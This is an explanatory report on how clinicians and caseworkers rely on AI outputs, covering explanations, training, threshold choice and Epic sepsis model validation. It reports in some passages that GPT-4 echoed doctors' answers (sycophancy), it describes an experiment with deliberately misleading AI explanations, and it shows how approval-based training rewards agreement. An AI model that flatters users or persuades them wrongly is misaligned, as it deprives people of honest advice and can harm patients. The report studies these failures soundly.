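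For treatment decisions, the pressure depends on whether the AI recommends standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice before a patient came to harm (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German physicians because German courts usually rely on medical experts rather than juries.

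In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer suffered harm from either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the two, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from the 1,202 Americans in the analysis:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
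|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice was rated about the same as one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Doctors were rated lowest when they rejected standard care that the AI had recommended. German physicians and German lay people also rated a doctor lower for rejecting advice to give standard care than for accepting it. Whether the doctor accepted or rejected nonstandard advice made no significant difference in either group.

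Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same ratings also mean that a doctor with a good reason to depart from standard care takes a greater risk in doing so when an AI recommends that care. The differences are modest, and participants were rating a written story rather than deciding a court case. All four American averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

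Legal uncertainty can also lead doctors to use AI less. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes doctors who prefer to use AI to confirm their own work while the law remains unsettled. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 18 studies in which most respondents, between 64% and 86%, thought that a physician who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. These respondents were answering a survey and did not risk a lawsuit. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might remove some of the legal pressure, depending on whether they also protect doctors who reject advice that turns out to be right.

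Official records don't show whether a user believed a wrong output or followed it out of caution, because the final decision is the same. To find out, an organisation could ask some users for a confidential judgement alongside the official one, in test cases that involve no real patient or claimant. If the confidential judgements are right and the official ones match the model's errors, the users can already recognise those errors, and the organisation has to change what happens to people who disagree.

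## Presenting the output and training its users

A deployer can counter some of these biases by changing when users see the output, how much of it they see, what comes with it and how they practise. Every change has a drawback, usually that it takes users more time, and a change that makes users less likely to accept wrong outputs may also make them reject more right ones.

### Who judges first

Showing users the model's answer first saves them time, but they may anchor on it. Users who judge the case before seeing the answer form their own view, but may then feel they have to defend it. An organisation can also have the user and the model assess the case separately and then compare the results.

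*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in a Stanford-led trial with 70 American doctors, who each worked through up to six written cases. The team gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case itself, list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. In one group, 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and decided whether to revise those answers.

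Doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary sources, 82% when they saw the model's answer after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone scored about 87%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of doctor-first to 7.6 in favour of model-first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

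This doesn't mean that consulting the model first is safer. The model alone scored higher than doctors working without it, so any arrangement that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The team did not plant wrong answers, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors catch them. In the doctor-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose after the second opinion in 52 cases and fell in 12.

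Doctors had gained little from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases in the randomised trial mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the difference. That is plausible, since the model alone did about equally well in both trials. But some of the improvement may come from familiarity with chatbots, because 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

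In the doctor-first order, the model's answers unexpectedly shifted toward the doctor's. The model was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but it received the case and the doctor's answers in the same message. The team later checked 29 cases from each group. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case 3% of the time, compared with 48% when it had seen them. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The team links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which developers can encourage by training models on people's ratings of their answers.

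A doctor may take the model's agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the doctor is right 75% of the time and the model 85%, and that they make mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the model instead repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases, they agree more often but are right in only 83% of the cases where they agree. Instructing the model to ignore the doctor's answer was evidently not enough, but the deployer can avoid the problem by running the model on the case before it receives that answer and comparing the two answers in a separate step. This takes the doctor almost no time.

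Showing the output early can also make what the user knows less useful. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in cases where its measured value was greatest. This pattern reversed when the radiologists saw the AI's prediction alongside the history. A radiology department could have staff read the history and record a view before seeing the prediction, but it would need to test whether this restores the history's benefit.

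In a live conversation, a doctor may not yet have a finished first judgement to protect from the AI's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestions arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient. An early suggestion can narrow a doctor's thinking, but it can also prompt a question that would be hard to ask after the patient has gone home.

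### A recommended action or a call for attention

An action signal specifies what the user should do, while an attention signal, such as Stanford's deterioration alert, only flags a case for a closer look.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. Chess suits the question because computers play it far better than people and researchers can measure the quality of every move. The participants played full games, and at some critical moments the AI showed them the best move, warned them that the moment was critical, or gave no help.

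Players did better with either signal than with no help. Those shown the best move did better on that move than those who received only a warning. But on the following moves, without guidance, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Players who had received a warning thought harder about the critical move and played better afterwards. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves. Novices gained less from them and often needed more explicit help.

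The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and an interrupted train of thought. The recommended move may also have led to a position that the player did not understand. In another chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that a strong model rates moves as if equally good ones will follow, which a person may fail to find. The value of an action is its immediate result plus the value of the situation it leads to, and the value of that situation depends on who has to act in it.

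The same problem can arise on a ward. Suppose a treatment succeeds 80% of the time if staff adjust the dose correctly every day and 50% of the time if they don't, while a simpler treatment succeeds 70% of the time either way. A model that assumes perfect care will recommend the first treatment. If the ward manages the daily adjustments for only half its patients, that treatment will succeed 65% of the time, so the simpler one would be better. The deployer should therefore evaluate recommended actions with the staff who will do the follow-up work.

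The advice in the chess results was almost always right, so they don't show how either signal affects people when the model is wrong. Novices gain the most from being told what to do, but in the studies of radiologists and radiographers described earlier, they were also the least able to reject a wrong suggestion. A hospital could give novices recommendations and have a senior colleague review the unusual cases. Attention signals are better suited to experts who have time to think. When there is no time, as when a pilot must avoid a collision, Poulidis and colleagues favour a recommended action, provided it is reliable.

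Attention signals also affect decisions. Users can make omission errors when no signal appears, and a busy user may not have time to investigate a warning that gives no hint of the problem.

A deployer who wants something between a bare warning and a full recommendation can choose how finely to show a score. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose grouping scores into broader bands, with boundaries chosen to offset users' known biases. Suppose a benefits office should open an inquiry whenever the risk of fraud is above 30%, but its caseworkers tend to wait until they see 50%. With two bands that meet at 30%, a claim at 35% appears in the upper band and is more likely to get attention. The label is still accurate, but caseworkers can no longer tell a claim at 35% from one at 90%. Boundaries chosen for one group of users also may not suit another.

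### What an explanation has to do

Deployers often add explanations, hoping that users will follow right outputs and reject wrong ones. An explanation can help users do this only if it gives them something to check. A nurse told that a patient is at high risk because the potassium result at 14:00 was 6.1 can check whether the blood sample was spoiled, but can't verify an explanation that cites only "the overall pattern of vital signs".

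An explanation that merely persuades makes users accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Suppose such an explanation halves both rates for the user from the earlier calculations, who catches 40% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of right ones. Per 1,000 decisions, she then adds a net 20 right ones instead of 40 with an 80% accurate model, and loses a net 7 instead of 14 with a 92% accurate model. She overrides fewer outputs, which helps when her overrides do more harm than good. If an explanation instead raised her catch rate to 60% without changing how often she overrides right outputs, she would add a net 80 right decisions with the weaker model and 2 with the stronger one.

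In a 2023 *JAMA* experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with help from models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and explanations in the form of heatmaps, which showed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, did not significantly reduce the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that in later work explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also finds that users defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

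Language models can explain themselves in prose, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

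| What radiologists saw | Model's main diagnosis right | Gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped physicians identify and correct its errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which would make it a remedy for under-reliance.

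GPT-4 also gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step, so its explanations were not the only difference between the groups. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the team adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but disappeared when they kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. This last comparison left out the cases where the model's help made the most difference, so it doesn't establish whether the explanations themselves helped.

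The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. When the list's top answer was wrong, radiologists still followed it at least 63% of the time. The model made different mistakes in each format, so some of its wrong answers may have been more convincing than others, but a deployer should not assume that listing alternatives makes users more critical. The step-by-step reasoning was also longer, averaging 189 words against 63 for the single diagnosis, and at 240 words a minute would take about half a minute more to read per case.

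In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases, then answered again after seeing a model's diagnosis and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but the result is another reason not to count on a model's reasoning to expose its errors. Rare diseases make this a hard test, since few physicians know enough about them to spot a false step in the reasoning.

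An explanation can be designed to mislead. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with honest or manipulated explanations. People trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. The most convincing misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. People were most vulnerable on hard tasks. The study measured trust, not professionals' decisions at work, but it suggests that a deployer should judge an explanation by whether users catch more errors with it, not by how much they like it.

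### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence figure is useful if it shows users where errors are likely. In the earlier example, a 92% accurate model made 14 errors in 700 routine cases and 66 in 300 unusual ones. If low confidence reliably marked the unusual cases, a user could concentrate on them and could catch most of the errors. She would probably miss the other 14, because the confidence figures for those cases would be high.

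*Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) explored this approach with 543 pairs of face photographs. A face-matching system that was right about 93.5% of the time decided whether each pair showed the same person, and human annotators then reviewed the pairs, starting with those on which the system was least certain. Joint accuracy improved further when annotators first reviewed the pairs on which two models disagreed. A deployer with two models could do the same without showing anyone a percentage. But mistakes that both models make confidently would be among the last to reach a person.

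Confidence figures can also mislead, as the moving-dots experiment and the hospital's badly calibrated paging scores showed. A deployer should therefore check the figures against local outcomes, separately for important groups of cases, before displaying them.

Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial of two such figures. Physicians see the model's overall accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in each case, and the researchers measure whether they accept fewer wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The overall accuracy could correct a general tendency to trust the model too much or too little, while the colours could direct attention to particular cases. Because the trial tests the two together, it can't show which of them works.

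### Making users think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they accept an output. The system may ask users for a first judgement, delay the output or require a reason for the final decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that, on average, people relied less on wrong AI suggestions with these designs than when they only received an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The participants were not professionals working in their own field.

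The Stanford-led trial gives a better idea of how much time answering first adds for doctors. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors answered first and 631 seconds when the model did, a difference that could be chance. However, six of the 43 doctors in the doctor-first group did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was unlikely to be chance.

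Requiring a first judgement would add about 26 hours per 1,000 cases at 92 seconds each, or under 8 hours if it were required only in 300 unusual cases. The 92-second figure comes from long diagnostic puzzles, so a quick yes-or-no judgement should take much less time.

Everett and colleagues also found that about 95% of the doctors in both groups would use the tool in their daily work. These doctors had volunteered for a study of AI and received $100 or $199 for an hour, so this is weak evidence that busy staff would accept the extra step. The six who departed from the procedure may be a better guide, because even paid volunteers sometimes skipped it.

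Users can evade a requirement to give a reason just as easily. If the system accepts "agree with AI", they will soon type it without thinking. It helps to ask for a fact about the case, such as a test result that supports the decision. The requirement should apply to both accepting and rejecting the output, so that agreeing isn't the easier option. To save time, the organisation could ask for reasons in a random sample of decisions.

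None of this is likely to help users who already reject good advice. Küper's dermatologists had to give a first judgement on every image and still rarely switched to a correct suggestion. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it can't show that the step made them reluctant to switch, but adding more friction would be unlikely to make them switch more often.

### Training on the model's own record

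General AI training can make users more cautious, but it doesn't tell them which of today's outputs is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians with AI training were still vulnerable to wrong advice. The trial randomly assigned them to receive either error-free recommendations or recommendations that included errors, and let each physician decide whether to use the model. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on this line of research, reports that diagnostic accuracy can improve significantly but that physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias when the model is wrong.

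Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the comparison shows how wrong advice affected trained physicians, not whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Practice with the actual model is more promising. In her doctoral research, Estévez Almenzar had people match faces and predict whether offenders would commit further crimes, with help from systems of varying accuracy. Inaccurate systems influenced people disproportionately when the task was difficult, probably because people had little basis for judging the advice themselves. In later experiments, some participants got a brief introduction to how well the system performed before they began. Their trust then matched its accuracy more closely, and they relied less on poor systems.

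The participants were not experts, and professionals may start with firmer views of both the task and the model. Still, practice cases with known answers show users immediately whether the output is right. On a difficult case at work, users often can't tell, and they may not find out for months.

Users can tell a good model from a poor one after a short introduction. A model that is right 92% of the time has about an 81% chance of getting at least nine of ten random cases right, compared with about 15% for a model that is right 70% of the time. But users learn little from ten random cases about where a good model fails, since the 92% model has a 43% chance of making no errors in them. The trainer should therefore add some of the model's real mistakes, group them by type and tell users how common each type is in ordinary work.

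Users also need to practise on right outputs, including some that look wrong. Suppose training on errors alone raises a user's catch rate from 40% to 50% but also raises her false overrides from 5% to 7%. With the 92% model, her overrides would then cause a net loss of 24 right decisions per 1,000, up from 14. The organisation can check for this by measuring both rates again after the training.

The feedback should address the reason people misuse the model. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described two experiments in which people gave an AI too little weight. Fact-checkers did so mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The radiologists in the large chest X-ray study judged their own information reasonably well but did not respond enough to the AI's. The fact-checkers probably need to see their own error rate, while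 the radiologists probably need to see how often the model was right when they disagreed with it.

Training can combine lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. The practice takes more effort to prepare than the lecture, because someone has to collect cases, establish the right answers and replace cases that users have memorised.

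### Choosing a change

The table matches common failures to the changes most likely to help.

| Failure | Change most likely to help | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept wrong outputs | Require a first judgement in unusual cases, and practise on the model's real errors | Moderate for non-experts, weak for professionals |
| Users reject right outputs | Show checkable reasoning, and give feedback on past disagreements | Weak to moderate: one experiment with radiologists supports showing reasoning, but the feedback is untested |
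| The model repeats the user's answer | Run the model before it receives that answer | Moderate: a large difference, but in only 58 cases |
| Users do worse once the advice stops | Give experts attention signals instead of recommended actions | Moderate in chess, untested at work |
| Users trust a poor model too much | Show them its record on cases with known answers before they start | Moderate for non-experts |
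| Users neglect what only they know | Have them record a view of the context before they see the output | Weak: an experiment with radiologists shows the problem, not the cure |

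## Refining the model from what happens in use

Better displays and training help users cope with a model's errors but don't correct them. Users have good reason to trust a model only if somebody finds its errors and corrects them. Suppose a nurse reports that the deterioration score is nearly always too high for dialysis patients, and a year later nothing has changed. She will probably stop reporting errors, so the hospital will lose one of its easiest ways to learn about the model, and she may start to ignore high scores in other patients.

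A model with an excellent record needs this attention too. Patients, treatments and laboratory equipment change, so a model that was right 92% of the time last year may be right less often now, and a user who relies on last year's figure can't tell.

### Finding the fault

A wrong decision can have at least five causes. The user may misread a correct output, an input may be missing or wrong, the threshold may be too high or too low, the local population may differ from the one the developer used, or the model itself may be poor. Retraining helps with only some of these. If nurses ignored correct alerts, for example, retraining the model will change something that worked, and the nurses will still ignore alerts.

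The user's reading of the output is the easiest to check. The organisation takes a sample of wrong decisions and looks at whether the output was right in each. If it usually was, users may have misunderstood it or had another reason to depart from it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out one likely misunderstanding, which is to read a risk score as a percentage. The paper examines the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. As with the hospital paging model, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

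The organisation can check whether the inputs caused a bad score by correcting them and running the same model again, as the researchers in Allegheny County did with the miscalculated child-protection scores. If a patient's score was low only because a blood result arrived late, adding the result will raise it. The hospital should then fix the delay rather than change the model.

A poor threshold and a poor model can produce the same complaint. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate. In both, the alerts catch 40 of the 50 and include 360 false alarms. Each hospital then raises its threshold enough to halve the false alarms. The first still catches 36 of the patients who deteriorate, so its model separates patients well and the old threshold was probably too low. The second catches only 22 because the higher threshold removes true and false alerts at nearly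 the same rate, so no threshold will help much.

Results from several sites are needed to tell a local problem from a general one. Patel and colleagues list results for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals, where its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worst at the two hospitals where about 12% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, and best at the two where fewer than 5% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The local population seems to matter. But even the best of these results was below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, which suggests a problem with the model or with how Epic tested it.

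A model can perform similarly at different sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that a different sepsis model, developed at Duke University, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 at four emergency departments in another health system.

| Fault | Evidence for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| User's reading | The output was right but the decision was wrong | Change the display or the training |
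| Missing or wrong input | The output becomes right when someone corrects the input | Repair the data supply, or withhold the score until the data arrive |
| Threshold | The model ranks cases well, but another threshold gives a better balance of misses and false alarms | Move the threshold |
| Local population | The model ranks cases well elsewhere and badly here, even with complete inputs | Retrain on local cases |
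| Model | The model ranks cases badly at most sites | Change its training data or inputs, or replace it |

A single error seldom shows whether a model needs refining, because even an accurate model makes some errors that nobody could have predicted. The organisation has to examine enough errors to see whether they have something in common.

### Choosing what to learn from

Retraining requires cases labelled with the right answers. An organisation can take these answers from users' overrides, from experts who review old cases, from later outcomes or from users' ratings.

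Users produce overrides every day at no extra cost, but refining the model on them can make it worse because some overrides are mistakes. The user from the earlier calculations makes 78 overrides in 1,000 cases with the 92% model, of which 32 are corrections and 46 are mistakes. A new version that reproduced her final decisions perfectly would be right in 14 fewer cases than the version it replaced. If the hospital also tested the new version against her decisions, the new version would appear to be right every time.

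Retraining a model on its users' overrides can also make it reproduce their prejudices. In the earlier benefits office example, caseworkers dismiss the flags on 40 of 100 innocent claimants in one ethnic group and 20 of 100 in another. Suppose the model has also flagged 100 real frauds in each group, and the caseworkers uphold all of those flags. The office then retrains the model, labelling claimants as honest if their flags were dismissed and as fraudulent if their flags were upheld.

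| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 200 | 200 |
| Real frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Flags that caseworkers dismiss | 40 | 20 |
| Claims that the training data count as fraud | 160 | 180 |
| Real fraud rate | 50% | 50% |
| Fraud rate in the training data | 80% | 90% |

If the new version can tell the groups apart, perhaps from postcodes, it will give the second group higher scores even though fraud is equally common in both. If nothing else distinguished the claims, the first group would score 80% and the second 90%. An office that then set its threshold at 85% would investigate everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. The prejudice from the caseworkers' past decisions would remain in the scores even if the office replaced every caseworker.

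It is safer to use overrides to choose which cases experts review. In the hospital example, experts could review all 78 overrides and a random 100 of the 922 outputs that the user accepted. They would find the 32 errors she corrected and about five that she missed. A random sample of 178 cases would contain only about 14 errors. At ten minutes a case, the review would take one expert about 30 hours. Because the reviewed cases include every override, where errors are more likely, the model would look far less accurate on them than it is in ordinary work.

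Experts make mistakes too, and they can anchor on the model's output as the pathologists did, so they should judge each case before they see that output or the user's decision. Having two experts work separately shows how often they disagree, and that disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the model. The experts may also not know something the user knew, such as how ill the patient looked. If the user recorded a reason for the override, the experts should read it after giving their first judgement.

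Later outcomes don't depend on an expert's opinion, but the model's output may have changed them, as with the patient on the ward who received fluids early because of a high score and then recovered. Outcomes are also missing for cases that nobody followed up, such as the claims whose flags the benefits office dismissed.

An organisation can collect outcome data that the model's output hasn't influenced by running the model silently before release, so that it produces scores but nobody sees them. After release, it could withhold the output in a random sample of cases. Withholding is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the output helps. Once a hospital has good evidence that an alert saves lives, it can't reasonably hide the alert to collect better data.

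### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much the choice of right answers matters. Epic, the medical records company whose deterioration index Stanford uses, released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.63, so the model scored a hospitalisation with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

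Part of the problem was how Epic had defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals and departments bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis rather than when it began.

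Suppose a patient develops sepsis at six in the morning and a doctor orders antibiotics at ten. Data labelled by when treatment was ordered put the start at ten. A model trained on these data gets credit for an alert at half past nine, although the patient has already been ill for three and a half hours. If no doctor ever recognises the sepsis, the data may count the patient as healthy. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that version 1 also used medication orders as inputs. The score could therefore rise because a doctor had already started treatment, and the doctor would learn nothing new from the resulting alert.

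Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered. They evaluated version 1 three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
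| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 looks good in the first row, but that row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The last row is closer to what a doctor needs from a warning, and there the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

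Version 1's use of clinicians' orders may not explain the whole fall in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model without orders among its inputs, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because less information is available. But Version 1's AUROC fell further, which supports the suspicion that it depended partly on what doctors had already done.

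Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

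The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the patients with sepsis. The 183 patients are a better argument, since earlier treatment might have saved some of them. To find these patients, clinicians would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else the staff could do with the time.

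Epic's best evidence came from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the sepsis warning displayed. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the warning. The trial tested the warning together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it, so it doesn't show that the scores were accurate. It suggests that a hospital that responds well to warnings can benefit from a mediocre model.

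Version 1 also performed poorly in a 2026 review by Patel and colleagues, which combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. Epic's description of the review is fair, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

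### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 2

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic released it in 2022. Version 1 added up its inputs with fixed weights. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train the model on their own patients' data.

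Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four American health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Comparing the new figures with the 2021 study's AUROC of 0.63 would be much less fair, because that study used different patients and another definition of sepsis.

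The results still differed a good deal between sites. The table gives the score at which version 2 caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
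| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. Michigan catches 60% at a threshold of 14 and would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Each system had trained the model on its own patients, so the same score may not mean the same thing at both.

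Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the count was available. Clinicians may already have recognised many of these patients, but a hospital that wants warnings for the rest needs faster blood tests, because retraining the model can't supply the missing input.

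Version 2 also did fairly well before clinicians acted. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a less encouraging result at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England. The AUROC of version 2 there was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

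Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would save staff time but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. A nurse deciding what to do now needs the number of alerts per case more than the overall AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies instead evaluate such models per patient, for instance by each patient's highest score.

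The new definition of sepsis doesn't fully solve the problem of learning from clinicians' actions. It requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, but an infection counts as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats for infection can't count as a case. An alert can also create a false case. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with an alert have sepsis, and another ten have organ damage from a different cause. If the alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for those ten, the records will show 30 cases, and the model will seem to be right 30% of the time.

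Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they found that recorded sepsis was about as common after version 2 was introduced as before. This is reassuring about the change from version 1 to version 2. It is less informative about the effect of alerts in general, because all four systems were already using alerts from version 1.

The study can't show which of Epic's changes helped, because all four systems had trained the model locally. It also didn't test whether fewer patients died. Strong evidence shows that version 2 ranks patients better than version 1, but hospitals can't yet tell from these results how many patients it will help.

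### User approval and GPT-4o

Users' ratings are even easier to collect than overrides, and a language model's developer may receive millions of them. But people can like a wrong answer. Suppose that users are like the doctor in the earlier example, who is right 75% of the time while the model is right 85% of the time. If they approve of answers that match their own, they will approve of about 68% of the model's answers. They would approve of every answer from a model that repeated their opinion, so training on their approval would favour that model, although it would be right only 75% of the time.

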